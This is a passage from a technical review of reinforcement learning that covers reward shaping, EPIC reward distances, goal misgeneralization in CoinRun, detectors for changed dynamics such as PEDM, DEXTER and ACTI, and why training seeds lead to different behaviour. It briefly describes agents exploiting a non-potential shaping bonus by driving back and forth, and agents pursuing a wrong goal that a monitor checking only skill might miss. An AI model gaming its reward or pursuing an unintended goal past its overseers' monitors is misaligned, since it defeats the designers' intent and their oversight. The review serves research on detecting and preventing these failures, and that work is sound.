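The loss from swapping the standing and walking rewards can depend heavily on which one the agent trained on. Without further training, a perfect standing policy would keep only about 17% of its reward if scored on walking, while a perfect walking policy that moves at exactly 1 m/s would keep 75% to 78% if scored on standing. The loss also depends on how fast the agent learned to walk, because a speed of 2 m/s still earns the full walking reward but at most about 55% of the standing reward.

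In the code, the two rewards share three of their four factors, and a humanoid lying on the floor earns almost nothing in either task. The code therefore doesn't support Barkley and colleagues' description of the rewards as "non-overlapping".

Their experiment also tests the retrained case rather than the frozen one, because they train a separate policy for each task. They record transitions while each policy runs without randomness. Their detector separates the two datasets, but the datasets differ in both behaviour and reward, so the result doesn't show that the detector responded to the reward.

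Other simulators' versions of the pair may differ in more than the reward. In ManiSkill's humanoid source code, adapted from the suite, only the standing robot starts facing a random direction, and the two tasks give the agent different observations. Moving a frozen policy between them would therefore test it on more than a changed reward.

### Changing every reward without changing the best policy

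How much an agent's behaviour changes after retraining depends on which policies the new reward favours. The size of the reward change is a poor guide to how much the behaviour will change.

The clearest demonstration comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one type of extra reward is always safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following to the reward for each transition:

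F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The same policies are optimal before and after the change.

The proof is short. Along any trajectory, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) remains if the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, or if the episode ends in a state with potential 0. The policy doesn't affect the starting state s₀, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

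For example, take a delivery vehicle at a depot with γ = 0.9. It can drop its load immediately for a reward of 5, which ends the episode. Or it can drive to a customer for a reward of 0 and then deliver for a reward of 10. Dropping the load is worth 5, and delivering it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so delivery is better. Now let the potential be 20 at the depot, −10 at the customer and 0 at the end of the episode:

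| Action | Old reward | F | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the load at the depot | 5 | 0 − 20 = −20 | −15 |
| Drive to the customer | 0 | −9 − 20 = −29 | −29 |
| Deliver | 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 20 |

Every reward has changed by at least 10, and driving to the customer now brings a large immediate loss. But dropping the load returns −15, and delivering it returns −29 + 0.9 × 20 = −11. Both returns have fallen by 20, the depot's potential, so delivery is still better by 4.

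Extra rewards of other kinds can lead to unwanted behaviour. Suppose the vehicle gets a bonus of 1 for each metre it moves towards the customer and no penalty for moving away. It can then drive back and forth over the same metre, collecting the bonus every second step until the episode ends. A potential prevents this because moving away subtracts the reward that moving closer added, apart from discounting. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that do not come from a potential.

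Adding the same amount to every reward can change which policy is best, but only if episodes can end early. For example, ManiSkill gives its walking humanoid a fixed reward at each timestep for being "alive" and ends the episode if the torso drops too low. The robot therefore collects more of this reward the longer it stays upright, even if it isn't walking.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Without assumptions about the environment, any reward change can make a worse policy optimal unless it comes from a potential or multiplies all rewards by a positive constant. If the dynamics are known, more changes preserve the optimal policies. Suppose a vehicle slips on 20% of its moves and gets a reward of 1 whether or not it slips. Changing the reward to 1.25 for a clean move and 0 for a slip keeps the average at 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so no policy's expected return changes. But on a dry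 floor, where the vehicle slips less often, the new rewards average more than 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by working out the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies.

These results concern optimal policies, which training may not reach. Shaping is meant to change how an agent learns, so retraining with shaped rewards may produce a different policy even though the optimal policies are the same. This can happen even when training reaches an optimal policy, if there are several.

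### A tiny change that reverses behaviour

If the delivery vehicle keeps its original rewards, except that dropping the load at the depot gives a reward of 8.99, delivery is still slightly better, at 9. Raising the reward for dropping the load by 0.02, to 9.01, makes the best policy never to leave the depot. The old policy's data were half driving and half delivering, while the new policy's data consist entirely of dropping the load, so the distance between them is 1.

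Shaping changed every reward by at least 10 without changing the best policy. Here, changing a single reward by 0.02 changes everything the best policy does, but a frozen policy that kept delivering would lose only 0.01 of return per episode.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Subtracting one reward function from another is therefore a bad way to compare them. Training a policy on each and comparing the results takes a lot of compute, and differences between training runs affect the outcome. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) introduced a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares reward functions in two steps without training a policy.

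The first step removes the effect of shaping. For each state s, EPIC computes μ(s), the average reward for leaving s when the action and the next state are random draws from fixed distributions. With μ̄ for the average of μ(s) over states, it replaces the reward R by

C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γμ(s′) − μ(s) − γμ̄

Shaping R with a potential Φ lowers μ(s) by Φ(s), up to a constant. The new terms therefore cancel the shaping exactly, so two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same C.

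The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't affect correlation, so the distance between the original and changed rewards is also 0. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this makes EPIC a pseudometric, which, unlike an ordinary distance, can be 0 for two functions that are not identical.

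Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance between two rewards bounds the return lost by optimising one when the other is the true reward. In their experiments, the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted the return of policies trained on the learned reward, even in unseen environments.

A small EPIC distance doesn't mean that the retrained agent will behave similarly, though. The delivery vehicle's 0.02 change gives a distance close to 0, but its old and new data have nothing in common.

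*STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC is "sound", meaning that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss of return relative to what is achievable. This is because EPIC can give weight to differences that never affect any policy. Suppose two reward functions both assign 1,000 to driving through a solid wall, which is impossible. Among possible actions, one function gives 1 for using the left exit and the other gives 1 for using the right. If the comparison includes enough drives through the wall, the correlation is nearly 1 and the distance nearly 0, but the best policy for either function gets no reward under the other. EPIC's limit on lost return still holds because it grows with the overall size of the rewards, which makes it very loose here.

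Impossible transitions are also a problem for learned rewards, because they are out of distribution. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that the first step of EPIC, a measure for comparing rewards, evaluates a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate.

### Two goals that agree during training

Two different reward functions can also give the same rewards for everything an agent encounters in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) demonstrated the consequences in CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and everything else gives 0. The coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end in training, but it was at a random reachable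 place in testing.

The trained agents could still handle the levels, but they often missed the coin and continued to the end. In every training level, getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end required the same behaviour, so nobody could tell from success in training which of the two goals an agent had learned. This is called goal misgeneralization, where an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

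This experiment changed only the coin's position, which is part of the starting state. The reward function stayed the same, and the coin was still worth 10. A detector might flag a coin in an unusual place, but a monitor that only checked whether the agent was moving skilfully through the level might not detect a problem.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Goal misgeneralization became less common as the share of these levels rose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and tried a different remedy, placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. An agent trained this way handled coins anywhere in the level. Even this modest variation was enough to separate the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the wall, since going to the wall no longer always led to the coin.

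*CoinRun* (2023) tested an agent that kept learning in the new levels without reward information. An ordinary agent, trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, again misgeneralized, while the one that kept learning pursued the coin. This is useful because a deployed agent may encounter new situations without any reward to show which goal was intended.

### When a new reward is in-distribution

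These training variations suggest that the reference could also be defined as a family of tasks instead of a single one. The standard model for this is the contextual MDP, which Kirk and colleagues use in their survey. Each state consists of an ordinary state and a context. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the context is drawn at the start of an episode and then stays fixed, so it can be thought of as the task for that episode. Like a level seed, the context can determine the reward as well as the dynamics.

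*Explore-Go* (2024) draws training and test tasks from the same distribution over contexts. A test task can therefore be in-distribution even if the agent has never encountered its reward function, just as a new cat photo is in-distribution for a classifier trained on other cat photos.

In the suite's code, the target speed in the humanoid tasks is a single setting, which is 0 for stand, 1 m/s for walk and 10 m/s for run. An agent trained only on stand has never been rewarded for walking, so walk is a reward shift. Suppose the designers instead draw a target speed between 0 and 2 m/s for each training episode and tell the agent what it is. Walk is then in-distribution, even if no training episode used exactly 1 m/s, but run is still outside the range.

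When the state includes the context, a single fixed reward function takes the target speed as an input, so a request for 10 m/s is an unusual starting state rather than a new reward. A detector can flag that state before the agent takes a step if the observations include the target speed. Otherwise, neither the agent nor a monitor that has only the agent's observations can determine which reward applies.

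Being in-distribution in this sense doesn't guarantee good performance. If only one training episode in 10,000 rewards walking pace, the agent may never learn to walk. A context outside the training range doesn't always lead to failure either. The agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of its levels also found coins where none had appeared during training.

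## How is a change in transition dynamics detected, and what is missed?

A new reward can leave an agent's states and actions unchanged, but a change in transition dynamics alters which state comes next when the agent takes an action it affects. Most detectors therefore learn what normally happens and measure how far new data depart from it.

The next state depends on the policy as well as the physics. Averaged over the policy's actions, the probability of moving from s to s′ is

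p_π(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a)

A detector that ignores actions learns this average, which can change if either π or P changes. In the two-corridor example, run A always moves from S to U. If D follows S instead, the agent may have chosen Down on a normal floor, as run B does, or a fault may have sent run A's Up move into the lower corridor. The states are identical in both cases, so only a detector that includes the action can distinguish (S, Down, D) from (S, Up, D).

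### Predicting the next state

Haider and colleagues use the action as well as the state in their detector, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). They record 50 episodes of a trained policy in the normal environment and fit five neural networks to 90% of the data. Each network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a variance for every component of the next state.

To score a transition, PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each of its five networks and compares all 1,000 with the actual next state. The score is the smallest mean squared error. One good prediction is enough to make a transition look normal, so ordinary randomness in the environment doesn't raise the score much.

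Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on four simulated tasks by changing the robot's mass, distorting its actions or applying an outside force. For severe changes, its average AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96. Including actions helped most clearly in CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole. The policy compensated so well for the severe changes that it lost only 2% of its reward and stayed among familiar states. A nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.49 without actions and 0.65 with them, while PEDM scored 0.96. For changes of about 1%, PEDM scored between 0.47 and 0.58, which Haider and colleagues consider acceptable because the policy lost at most 1% of its reward.

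Using the spread of the predictions as the score gave only 0.48 to 0.74. The spread depends only on the state and action, so it can't detect that a familiar action now has a different result.

Haider and colleagues call PEDM "agnostic to the control policy", meaning that it can monitor any controller. They did not fit it to data from one policy and test it on data from another. A model fitted to one policy's data might fail that test, although a perfect model of P(s′|s,a) would pass. Suppose a vehicle's position changes by its action, so s′ = s + a, and the policy in the reference data always chooses a = 1. The rule s′ = s + 1 fits those data equally well. If a new policy chooses a = −1, that rule's prediction is off by 2, even though the physics is the same. Reference data with varied actions would rule out s′ = s + 1.

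Danesh and Fern's detector, the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), forecasts each sensor reading from the earlier readings in the episode, without using actions. Five models each produce eight forecast samples, and the score is the average absolute difference between these 40 samples and the actual reading. RIQN can also forecast several steps ahead by feeding its own predictions back in. This helped it detect slow sensor drift, but one-step forecasts were usually better for sudden sensor faults.

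The AUROC, averaged over RIQN and three simpler predictors, was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults but only 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics, depending on the task. Yet the changes in dynamics tended to reduce the policy's reward more than the sensor faults did. The detectors also raised false alarms on roughly 10% of normal time steps, which Danesh and Fern consider far too often for practical use.

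RIQN scored between 0.42 and 0.67 when Haider and colleagues tested it on their own severe changes. They could not reproduce its original results, so these scores may understate what it can do.

### Patterns that single steps do not show

A fault can also change how readings relate to each other over time while leaving each one plausible. Nasvytis and colleagues isolate this problem in a test called ARTS, where the underlying state is constant and the agent receives only noise. At first, each noise value is independent of the others. After the change, the noise follows

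Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where εₜ is fresh random noise, so each value resembles the one before. In a variant, each value resembles the one two steps earlier.

PEDM does no better than chance on this test. It has learned the range over which readings vary, and a correlated reading can still fall within that range. When it does, at least one of PEDM's 1,000 predictions is likely to be close to it.

Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER to find such patterns. It takes the last ten states and calculates many statistics for each state variable, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores each variable's statistics. This algorithm splits data at random points and treats a sample as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. DEXTER averages the scores over the variables.

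An extension, DEXTER+C, adds up small deviations with a cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

Aₜ is the current DEXTER score and Ā is the average on normal data. An alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold. If the normal average is 0.40 and a fault raises it to 0.43, a single score may not stand out, but S will grow by about 0.03 per step, or 0.6 over 20 steps. In ARTS, DEXTER+C took an average of 20 steps to detect the one-step correlation and 28 to detect the two-step correlation. PEDM with the same rule reached the 200-step limit in both cases.

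The ranking reverses for strong physical disturbances:

| Test | PEDM AUROC | DEXTER AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ARTS, one-step correlation | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| ARTS, two-step correlation | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| CartPole, minor action noise | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| CartPole, severe action noise | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| CartPole, severe outside force | 1.00 | 0.56 |

With severe action noise, each action has an unexpected result, which PEDM can detect immediately. The policy then corrects the error, so a window of states may look fairly normal. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining PEDM with a detector that examines windows of states.

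Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replace DEXTER's 794 statistics per variable with two. One is the average over the ten-step window. The other measures how similar the last value is to the earlier ones:

k = c × exp(−d/σ²)

Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the last value and each earlier value, and c and σ are settings. DEEDEE took about 2 seconds to train on 45 episodes, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

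DEEDEE detects correlated noise even though neither of its statistics measures correlation over time. Aljaafari and colleagues leave the reason open, but the average may explain it. If independent noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten values has a standard deviation of 0.32, because highs and lows tend to cancel. If neighbouring values instead have a correlation of 0.95, highs and lows come in long runs, and the average has a standard deviation of 0.92. Averages far from zero therefore become much more common, even if the individual values are no larger. Consistent with this, a version of DEEDEE that used only the average still scored 0.80 to 0.87 on CartPole with correlated sensor noise.

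DEEDEE reports beating PEDM in all 12 tests with correlated sensor noise, but its results show 11 wins. PEDM won on Reacher, the two-link arm, with strong one-step noise, scoring 0.87 to DEEDEE's 0.82. Like DEXTER, DEEDEE is weak at detecting sudden physical changes. On Reacher with severe action noise, it scored 0.65 and PEDM scored 0.99.

### Why time within an episode distorts the scores

These experiments usually start an episode normally, introduce a fault partway through and compare the detector's scores before and after. The faulty data always come later, so a detector can get a good result without detecting the fault. For example, a detector that only counts time steps gives every later state a higher score than every earlier one, so its AUROC is 1.0 even if nothing has gone wrong. Starting the fault at a random time doesn't solve this, because the faulty steps still come last.

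Real detectors have milder versions of this problem. For instance, a lander moves differently high above the ground than at touchdown, and a model may predict one phase better than the other. The effect can also lower the AUROC. In the CartPole tests by Haider and colleagues, several detectors scored only 0.23 to 0.30 on minor changes. The robot first moved into a stable position, and this phase was rarer in the data than the long stable phase, so normal early steps looked more unusual than later steps with the fault.

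*OOD-RL-Bench* (July 2026) uses matched-time negatives. Each faulty episode has a normal counterpart with the same simulation seed. The benchmark compares a score at, for example, step 300 of the faulty episode with scores from normal episodes at the same stage, rather than with scores from before the fault. A detector that only counts steps would then get an AUROC of 0.5.

The benchmark tested eight detectors on LunarLander, using a single trained policy. Each detector learned from 30 normal episodes and faced 20 episodes for each of nine faults:

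| Fault | What happens | Best matched-time AUROC | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Readings become noisy | 0.999 | Time-series features |
| Feature dropout | Random readings become zero | 0.998 | Time-series features |
| Correlation break | Readings swap places in time | 0.999 | Time-series features |
| Regime switch | Readings shift and vary more | 0.997 | State density |
| Observation delay | Old readings replace current ones | 0.697 | PEDM |
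| Stuck actuator | The machine repeats an earlier action | 0.919 | State density |
| Dynamics scaling | Every change of state becomes larger | 0.927 | PEDM |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Changes become larger only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | PEDM |
| Gradual drift | Scaling builds up over 200 steps | 0.869 | PEDM |

PEDM was the best detector for all three changes to the dynamics, but a change tied to a single action was still hard to detect. Delayed readings were also hard to detect because each was a normal reading from a few steps earlier. The benchmark applied the first five faults to saved records, so the policy never reacted to them. On a real machine, a faulty reading could change the next action and everything after it.

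When the times were matched, the AUROC of a detector based on how quickly neighbouring trajectories diverge fell from 0.901 to 0.539. This detector also separated early from late steps with an AUROC of 0.812 in episodes without a fault. PEDM's AUROC fell less, from 0.935 to 0.874.

The CartPole and Reacher results for DEXTER may reflect the same problem. In nine out of ten pairs, its AUROC was higher for the minor version of a fault than for the severe one. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute its weakness on severe faults to its need for a longer window, but this doesn't explain why its AUROC would improve as a fault gets weaker. If DEXTER's scores rise during normal episodes, a change that barely affects the data could still appear detectable. Later tests on six other tasks found no such rise, so this is only a possible explanation.

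### Does it help to predict backwards as well?

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) introduces ACTI, which adds a model that runs backwards. A forward model estimates the next state from the current state and action. A reverse model estimates the previous state from the next state and the same action. ACTI compares how well the two explain a transition:

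iₜ = log q_f(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) − log q_r(sₜ|sₜ₊₁,aₜ)

If a transition is hard to predict in both directions, some of that difficulty should cancel out. ACTI then subtracts the normal average of iₜ at that time step, divides by the normal standard deviation and takes the absolute value. The final score is the average of the last 20 results. A deployed detector can use this correction for each time step, but it can't rely on a matched normal episode because a real machine doesn't have one.

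The tests compared 15 detectors on six tasks, with ten separately trained policies per task. ACTI had the highest average matched-time AUROC, at 0.958, while PEDM scored 0.917 and DEXTER 0.905. On the weakest faults, ACTI scored 0.923, PEDM 0.827 and DEXTER 0.780. ACTI was more than 100 times faster than PEDM.

The reverse model did not measurably improve this result. ACTI-Forward, which uses only the forward model with the same correction and averaging, had an AUROC 0.002 higher than the version with both models, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also raised alarms about two steps sooner and had a significantly higher area under the precision-recall curve. The paper therefore recommends ACTI-Forward.

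Averaging scores over 20 steps instead of using a single step raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040 at medium severity, but delayed alarms by about four steps. The correction for each time step added 0.009. PEDM scores single transitions without this correction, so much of ACTI's lead over PEDM may come from how it processes its scores rather than from a better model of the dynamics.

The overall ranking is also weak evidence of how well the detectors catch changed physics, because it includes only the four faults that the experimenters could control reliably on every task. Three of them are the noise, dropout and regime-switch faults in the readings. The fourth is a stuck actuator, where the log contains the action the policy requested, not the one the machine carried out. The LunarLander tests also included changes to the dynamics, and there ACTI and PEDM scored almost the same, with 0.805 and 0.790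 for dynamics scaling and 0.724 and 0.729 for gradual drift. When the dynamics changed for only some actions, ACTI did much better than PEDM on Breakout (about 0.90 against 0.60), but no detector exceeded 0.65 on Acrobot, a task with a swinging two-link arm.

Including the action raised ACTI's AUROC by only 0.010, although an earlier trial with one policy and unmatched times had suggested a gain of 0.09. The paper attributes the small gain to policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state, so the action adds little information. Tests with a fixed policy can therefore make it seem safe to leave actions out, but the omission could matter much more when a new policy chooses different actions in the same states.

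None of the 15 detectors uses rewards, so their scores stayed exactly the same when the experimenters changed only the rewards. A CUSUM detector that monitored rewards reached an AUROC of 0.96 for the largest change.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Prashant and colleagues claim that their detector, COTD, detects OOD transitions at a guaranteed rate, which is a stronger claim than a good average score. COTD consists of five conditional variational autoencoders. Each one compresses and reconstructs the next state, given the current state but not the action. Pairs of current and next states that were common in training should be easier to reconstruct, so a large error suggests an unusual transition.

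The guarantee relies on conformal prediction, a method that compares a new score with a calibration set of earlier ones. Suppose we have 99 scores from normal transitions and one new normal score, and that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new score then has a 5% chance of being among the five highest. If an alarm goes off whenever a new score exceeds the 95th of the 99 calibration scores in ascending order, the false-alarm rate is 5%. (This ignores ties.)

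The calculation uses only normal data, so it can't show how often the alarm will detect a change. Suppose a vehicle slips on half its moves during training, and someone then repairs the floor so that the vehicle never slips. The transition probabilities have changed, but every transition that now occurs was common before, so a detector that scores one transition at a time is unlikely to raise more alarms. *OOD-RL-Bench* also warns that autoencoders can reconstruct some OOD data too well, which would make a real change look normal.

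Prashant and colleagues instead sort the normal errors from smallest to largest and set the threshold at position δ, where δ = 0.05 corresponds to the lowest 5%. An error at or above this threshold counts as a sign of OOD data. For a single network, about 95% of normal transitions also meet this criterion. This makes 1 − δ a false-alarm rate. It is also a minimum detection rate only if we assume that changed transitions have errors at least as large as normal ones. Raising an alarm at random 95% of the time would also detect 95% of changed transitions, without any model.

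Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate makes false alarms frequent. To reduce them, COTD raises an alarm only if all five networks have large errors, but this makes it more likely to miss a change. Even if the assumption about larger errors holds, each network's error could have a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, so the guaranteed detection rate drops to 75% unless the networks tend to fail together.

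The limit on false alarms also assumes that every ordering of the scores is equally likely. This assumption fails because consecutive transitions in an episode resemble each other and errors can vary with time. DEXTER+C avoids this problem by using the highest cumulative sum from each normal episode, since separate episodes can be independent. It targets false alarms in 1% of episodes. But the published pseudocode lets the sums fall below zero when it sets the threshold, then resets negative sums to zero during detection. The reset can only make a sum larger, so the actual false-alarm rate could exceed 1%.

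COTD's scores contain useful information. In environments with altered physics or actions, its average AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 across four tasks, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM. For rare or unpredictable states in an unchanged environment, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. But AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so these results do not test the guarantee at any particular one.

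### A new policy in the same environment

An operator who retrains an agent needs to know whether the old detector will treat the new policy as a fault. No experiment in these papers tested this, so we inferred the last column of this table from how the detectors work.

| Detector | What the score depends on | Could a new policy trigger it in unchanged physics? (analysis, untested) |
|---|---|---|
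| PEDM | Next state, given the state and action | Yes, where the reference data contain few similar state-action pairs |
| RIQN | Next readings, given earlier readings | Yes, if different actions lead to different readings |
| DEXTER | Many statistics of the last ten states | Yes, if the agent moves differently |
| DEEDEE | Average and similarity over the last ten states | Yes, if the values or short-term movements differ |
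| COTD | Next state, given the current state | Yes, even if every state is familiar |
| ACTI | Forward and backward predictions, given the action and time step | Yes, for unfamiliar pairs, different timing or different routes into a state |
| ACTI-Forward | Forward prediction, given the action and time step | Yes, for unfamiliar pairs or different timing |

Timing matters for both versions of ACTI because they compare each score with what was normal at that time step. If the new policy lands a spacecraft 50 steps earlier, the detector compares the touchdown scores with those that were normal during flight.

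ACTI's reverse model has another weakness, which more data from the old policy would not fix. The probability of each possible previous state depends on how often the policy visits it:

p(s|s′,a) ∝ d^π(s,a) P(s′|s,a)

Suppose the action Forward leads to the same exit from two different rooms. If the old policy nearly always reached the exit from the left room and the new one nearly always reaches it from the right, the reverse model will predict the new transitions poorly. The forward model may still predict them well if the old data included enough examples from both rooms. This is another reason to prefer ACTI-Forward.

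Retraining could also trigger a detector that checks only for unusual states. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the state-density detector was best at finding the stuck actuator because the fault soon pushed the lander into unusual states, but a new policy could fly the lander to the same states without any fault.

None of the seven papers behind these detectors and benchmarks uses a second training seed as a control. This would mean fitting a detector to one policy and testing it on normal episodes from another policy trained on the same task with a different seed.

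The ACTI experiments come closest to testing whether a detector still works after a change of policy, because they use ten training seeds for each task. But each policy has its own detector, fitted and calibrated on that policy's data, so the results show only that the method works repeatedly. Running each detector on the nine other policies would give 90 tests per task without further training. Each test could measure the AUROC for separating the new policy's normal episodes from the old policy's. It would be close to 0.5 if both sets of episodes scored about the same. If it were near 1.0, an alarm after retraining would not be evidence that the physics had changed.

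## Why do training runs that differ only in their random seed end in different behaviour?

A small random difference at the start of training can grow, because what an agent learns affects the data it collects next. If the task has several good solutions, later training may never remove the difference.

### How an early accident lasts

Many algorithms learn a value function Q(s,a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The critic, the network that computes Q, starts with random weights, so its first estimates are arbitrary. The agent favours the actions with the highest estimates, so it collects most of its data on those actions. Those data change the estimates, which determine what data the agent collects next.

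Suppose a vehicle can take a left or a right route, and each gives a reward of 1. It takes the route with the higher estimated reward, then moves that estimate halfway towards the reward it received. If the random initial weights give estimates of 0.02 for left and 0.01 for right, the vehicle goes left and the left estimate rises to 0.51. The right estimate is still 0.01, so the vehicle goes left again. A run that starts with the estimates swapped will settle on the right route. An occasional exploratory trip usually doesn't change this, because one trip raises the other route's estimate only to about 0.5, while the usual route's estimate is already close to 1.

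If the right route instead gives a reward of 2, a single exploratory trip raises its estimate to 1.005. The left estimate can never exceed 1, so the vehicle switches. But in a longer task, reaching the better reward may take a series of unusual actions that random exploration rarely completes. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) notes that poor initial weights or unlucky early actions can leave an agent in a local optimum, where it never earns a high reward. A seed can therefore lead to a worse policy or to a different one that is just as good.

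### Equal returns, different actions

An identity that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use as a starting point shows why equal returns don't imply equal behaviour. Let A^π(s,a) be the advantage of an action, meaning how much more return the agent can expect by taking a in s and then following π than by following π straight away. For any two policies π and π′,

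J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d^π′(s,a) A^π(s,a)

If π′ takes only actions with an advantage of zero, every term is zero and the returns are equal, even if the two policies visit very different states and take very different actions, as the two-corridor agents do. The returns can also be equal because π′ does better in some states and worse in others, and the differences cancel.

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, found this pattern in a medical task. They trained agents on the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to recommend one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Agents trained with different seeds had similar estimated values and their use of fluid varied little, but their use of vasopressors varied considerably.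 The differences between seeds were much larger when the reward depended on long-term outcomes.

All the agents made recommendations for the same test patients, so their differences can't come from having reached different states. The comparison may understate the disagreement, because it measured only how often each agent recommended each combination overall. Two agents that recommended the same doses equally often, but for different patients, would look identical. However, the policies may not be equally good. No one treated patients with them, and Lu and colleagues warn that estimates of a policy's value from old records can have high variance and bias.

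This study also shows that runs can diverge even when an agent's actions don't affect its training data. The agents learned from a fixed set of patient records, and different random starting points were enough to produce different policies.

### How far apart can the visited states be?

Even two policies that nearly always agree may visit very different states. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on this difference:

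‖d^π′ − d^π‖₁ ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) × E[D_TV(π′‖π)[s]]

The left side is the L1 distance between the policies' discounted state distributions. This is twice the total variation distance, so its maximum is 2. On the right, D_TV is the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in a state, and E averages it over the states that π visits. If both policies are deterministic, this average is the share of π's discounted visits on which the two would act differently.

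The proof has two main steps:

- **One step of difference:** The physics is the same for both policies, so their next-state distributions can't differ by more than their action probabilities do. Averaged over π's states, the L1 distance between them is at most 2E[D_TV].
- **Lasting effects:** Once the agents are in different states, they may stay apart for the rest of the run. The discounted weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). The extra factor of γ arises because both agents start from the same distribution, so they can't be apart until the second step.

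With γ = 0.99 and an average difference of 0.01, the limit is 198 × 0.01 = 1.98, almost the maximum of 2. With γ = 0.9, it is only 0.18. A 1% difference in actions could therefore lead to almost completely different states when γ = 0.99, but the limit doesn't show that this usually happens.

For the same difference between policies, the actual distance depends on whether the agent can undo its actions. Suppose policy π always stays in a room, while π′ leaves with probability 0.01 at each step. If the door locks behind the agent, π′ spends about half of its discounted time outside, and the L1 distance is 0.995. If the agent always returns on the next step, the distance is 0.02.

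The distance can therefore be much larger in tasks where some outcomes, such as a fall, are irreversible than in tasks where the agent soon returns to familiar states.

### What differences in scores can show

Early studies of seeds mostly compared scores. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the simulated running robot HalfCheetah ten times with the TRPO algorithm, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if the groups had used different algorithms.

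There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and in some of them the two groups will look very different by chance. The result shows that an average of five runs can mislead, but not how often it will. It also doesn't show whether the robots moved differently, because Henderson and colleagues compared only returns.

To measure how much a single trained agent's scores vary, Clary and colleagues trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every trained agent play 100 games. In some cases, all ten seeds had similar, wide ranges of scores. Someone who tested each agent only a few times could mistake that variation for a difference between seeds. In Q*bert, the scores of agents trained with one algorithm fell into two clusters, and the average score, about 2,425, was among the least common.

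### Repeating the test and repeating the training

To measure the effect of a seed, an experimenter has to know how much the results vary when the same trained policy repeats the test. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) measured both kinds of variation on a real robot arm. The study used imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy human demonstrations without receiving a reward, so its numbers may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. Each test consisted of ten fixed arrangements of the balls.

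In 12 cases, Cowling tested the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained policy, twice on the same ten arrangements. The two scores differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10. The outcome changed in 40 of the 120 repeated attempts, close to the 44 expected if each attempt succeeded independently at that checkpoint's average rate. Cowling calculates that two sets of ten attempts must differ by about six successes before chance is an unlikely explanation.

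By this standard, many apparent seed effects disappear. For ACT, one of the four types of policy in the study, most differences between models with different seeds were small enough to be due to chance. For another type, Diffusion Policy, one model trained on 100 demonstrations scored 6 out of 10. Another with a different seed scored 0, and 0 again when Cowling repeated the test, which suggests a real difference between the models. But one of the models trained on 200 demonstrations scored 7 in its first test and 2 when tested again six days later.

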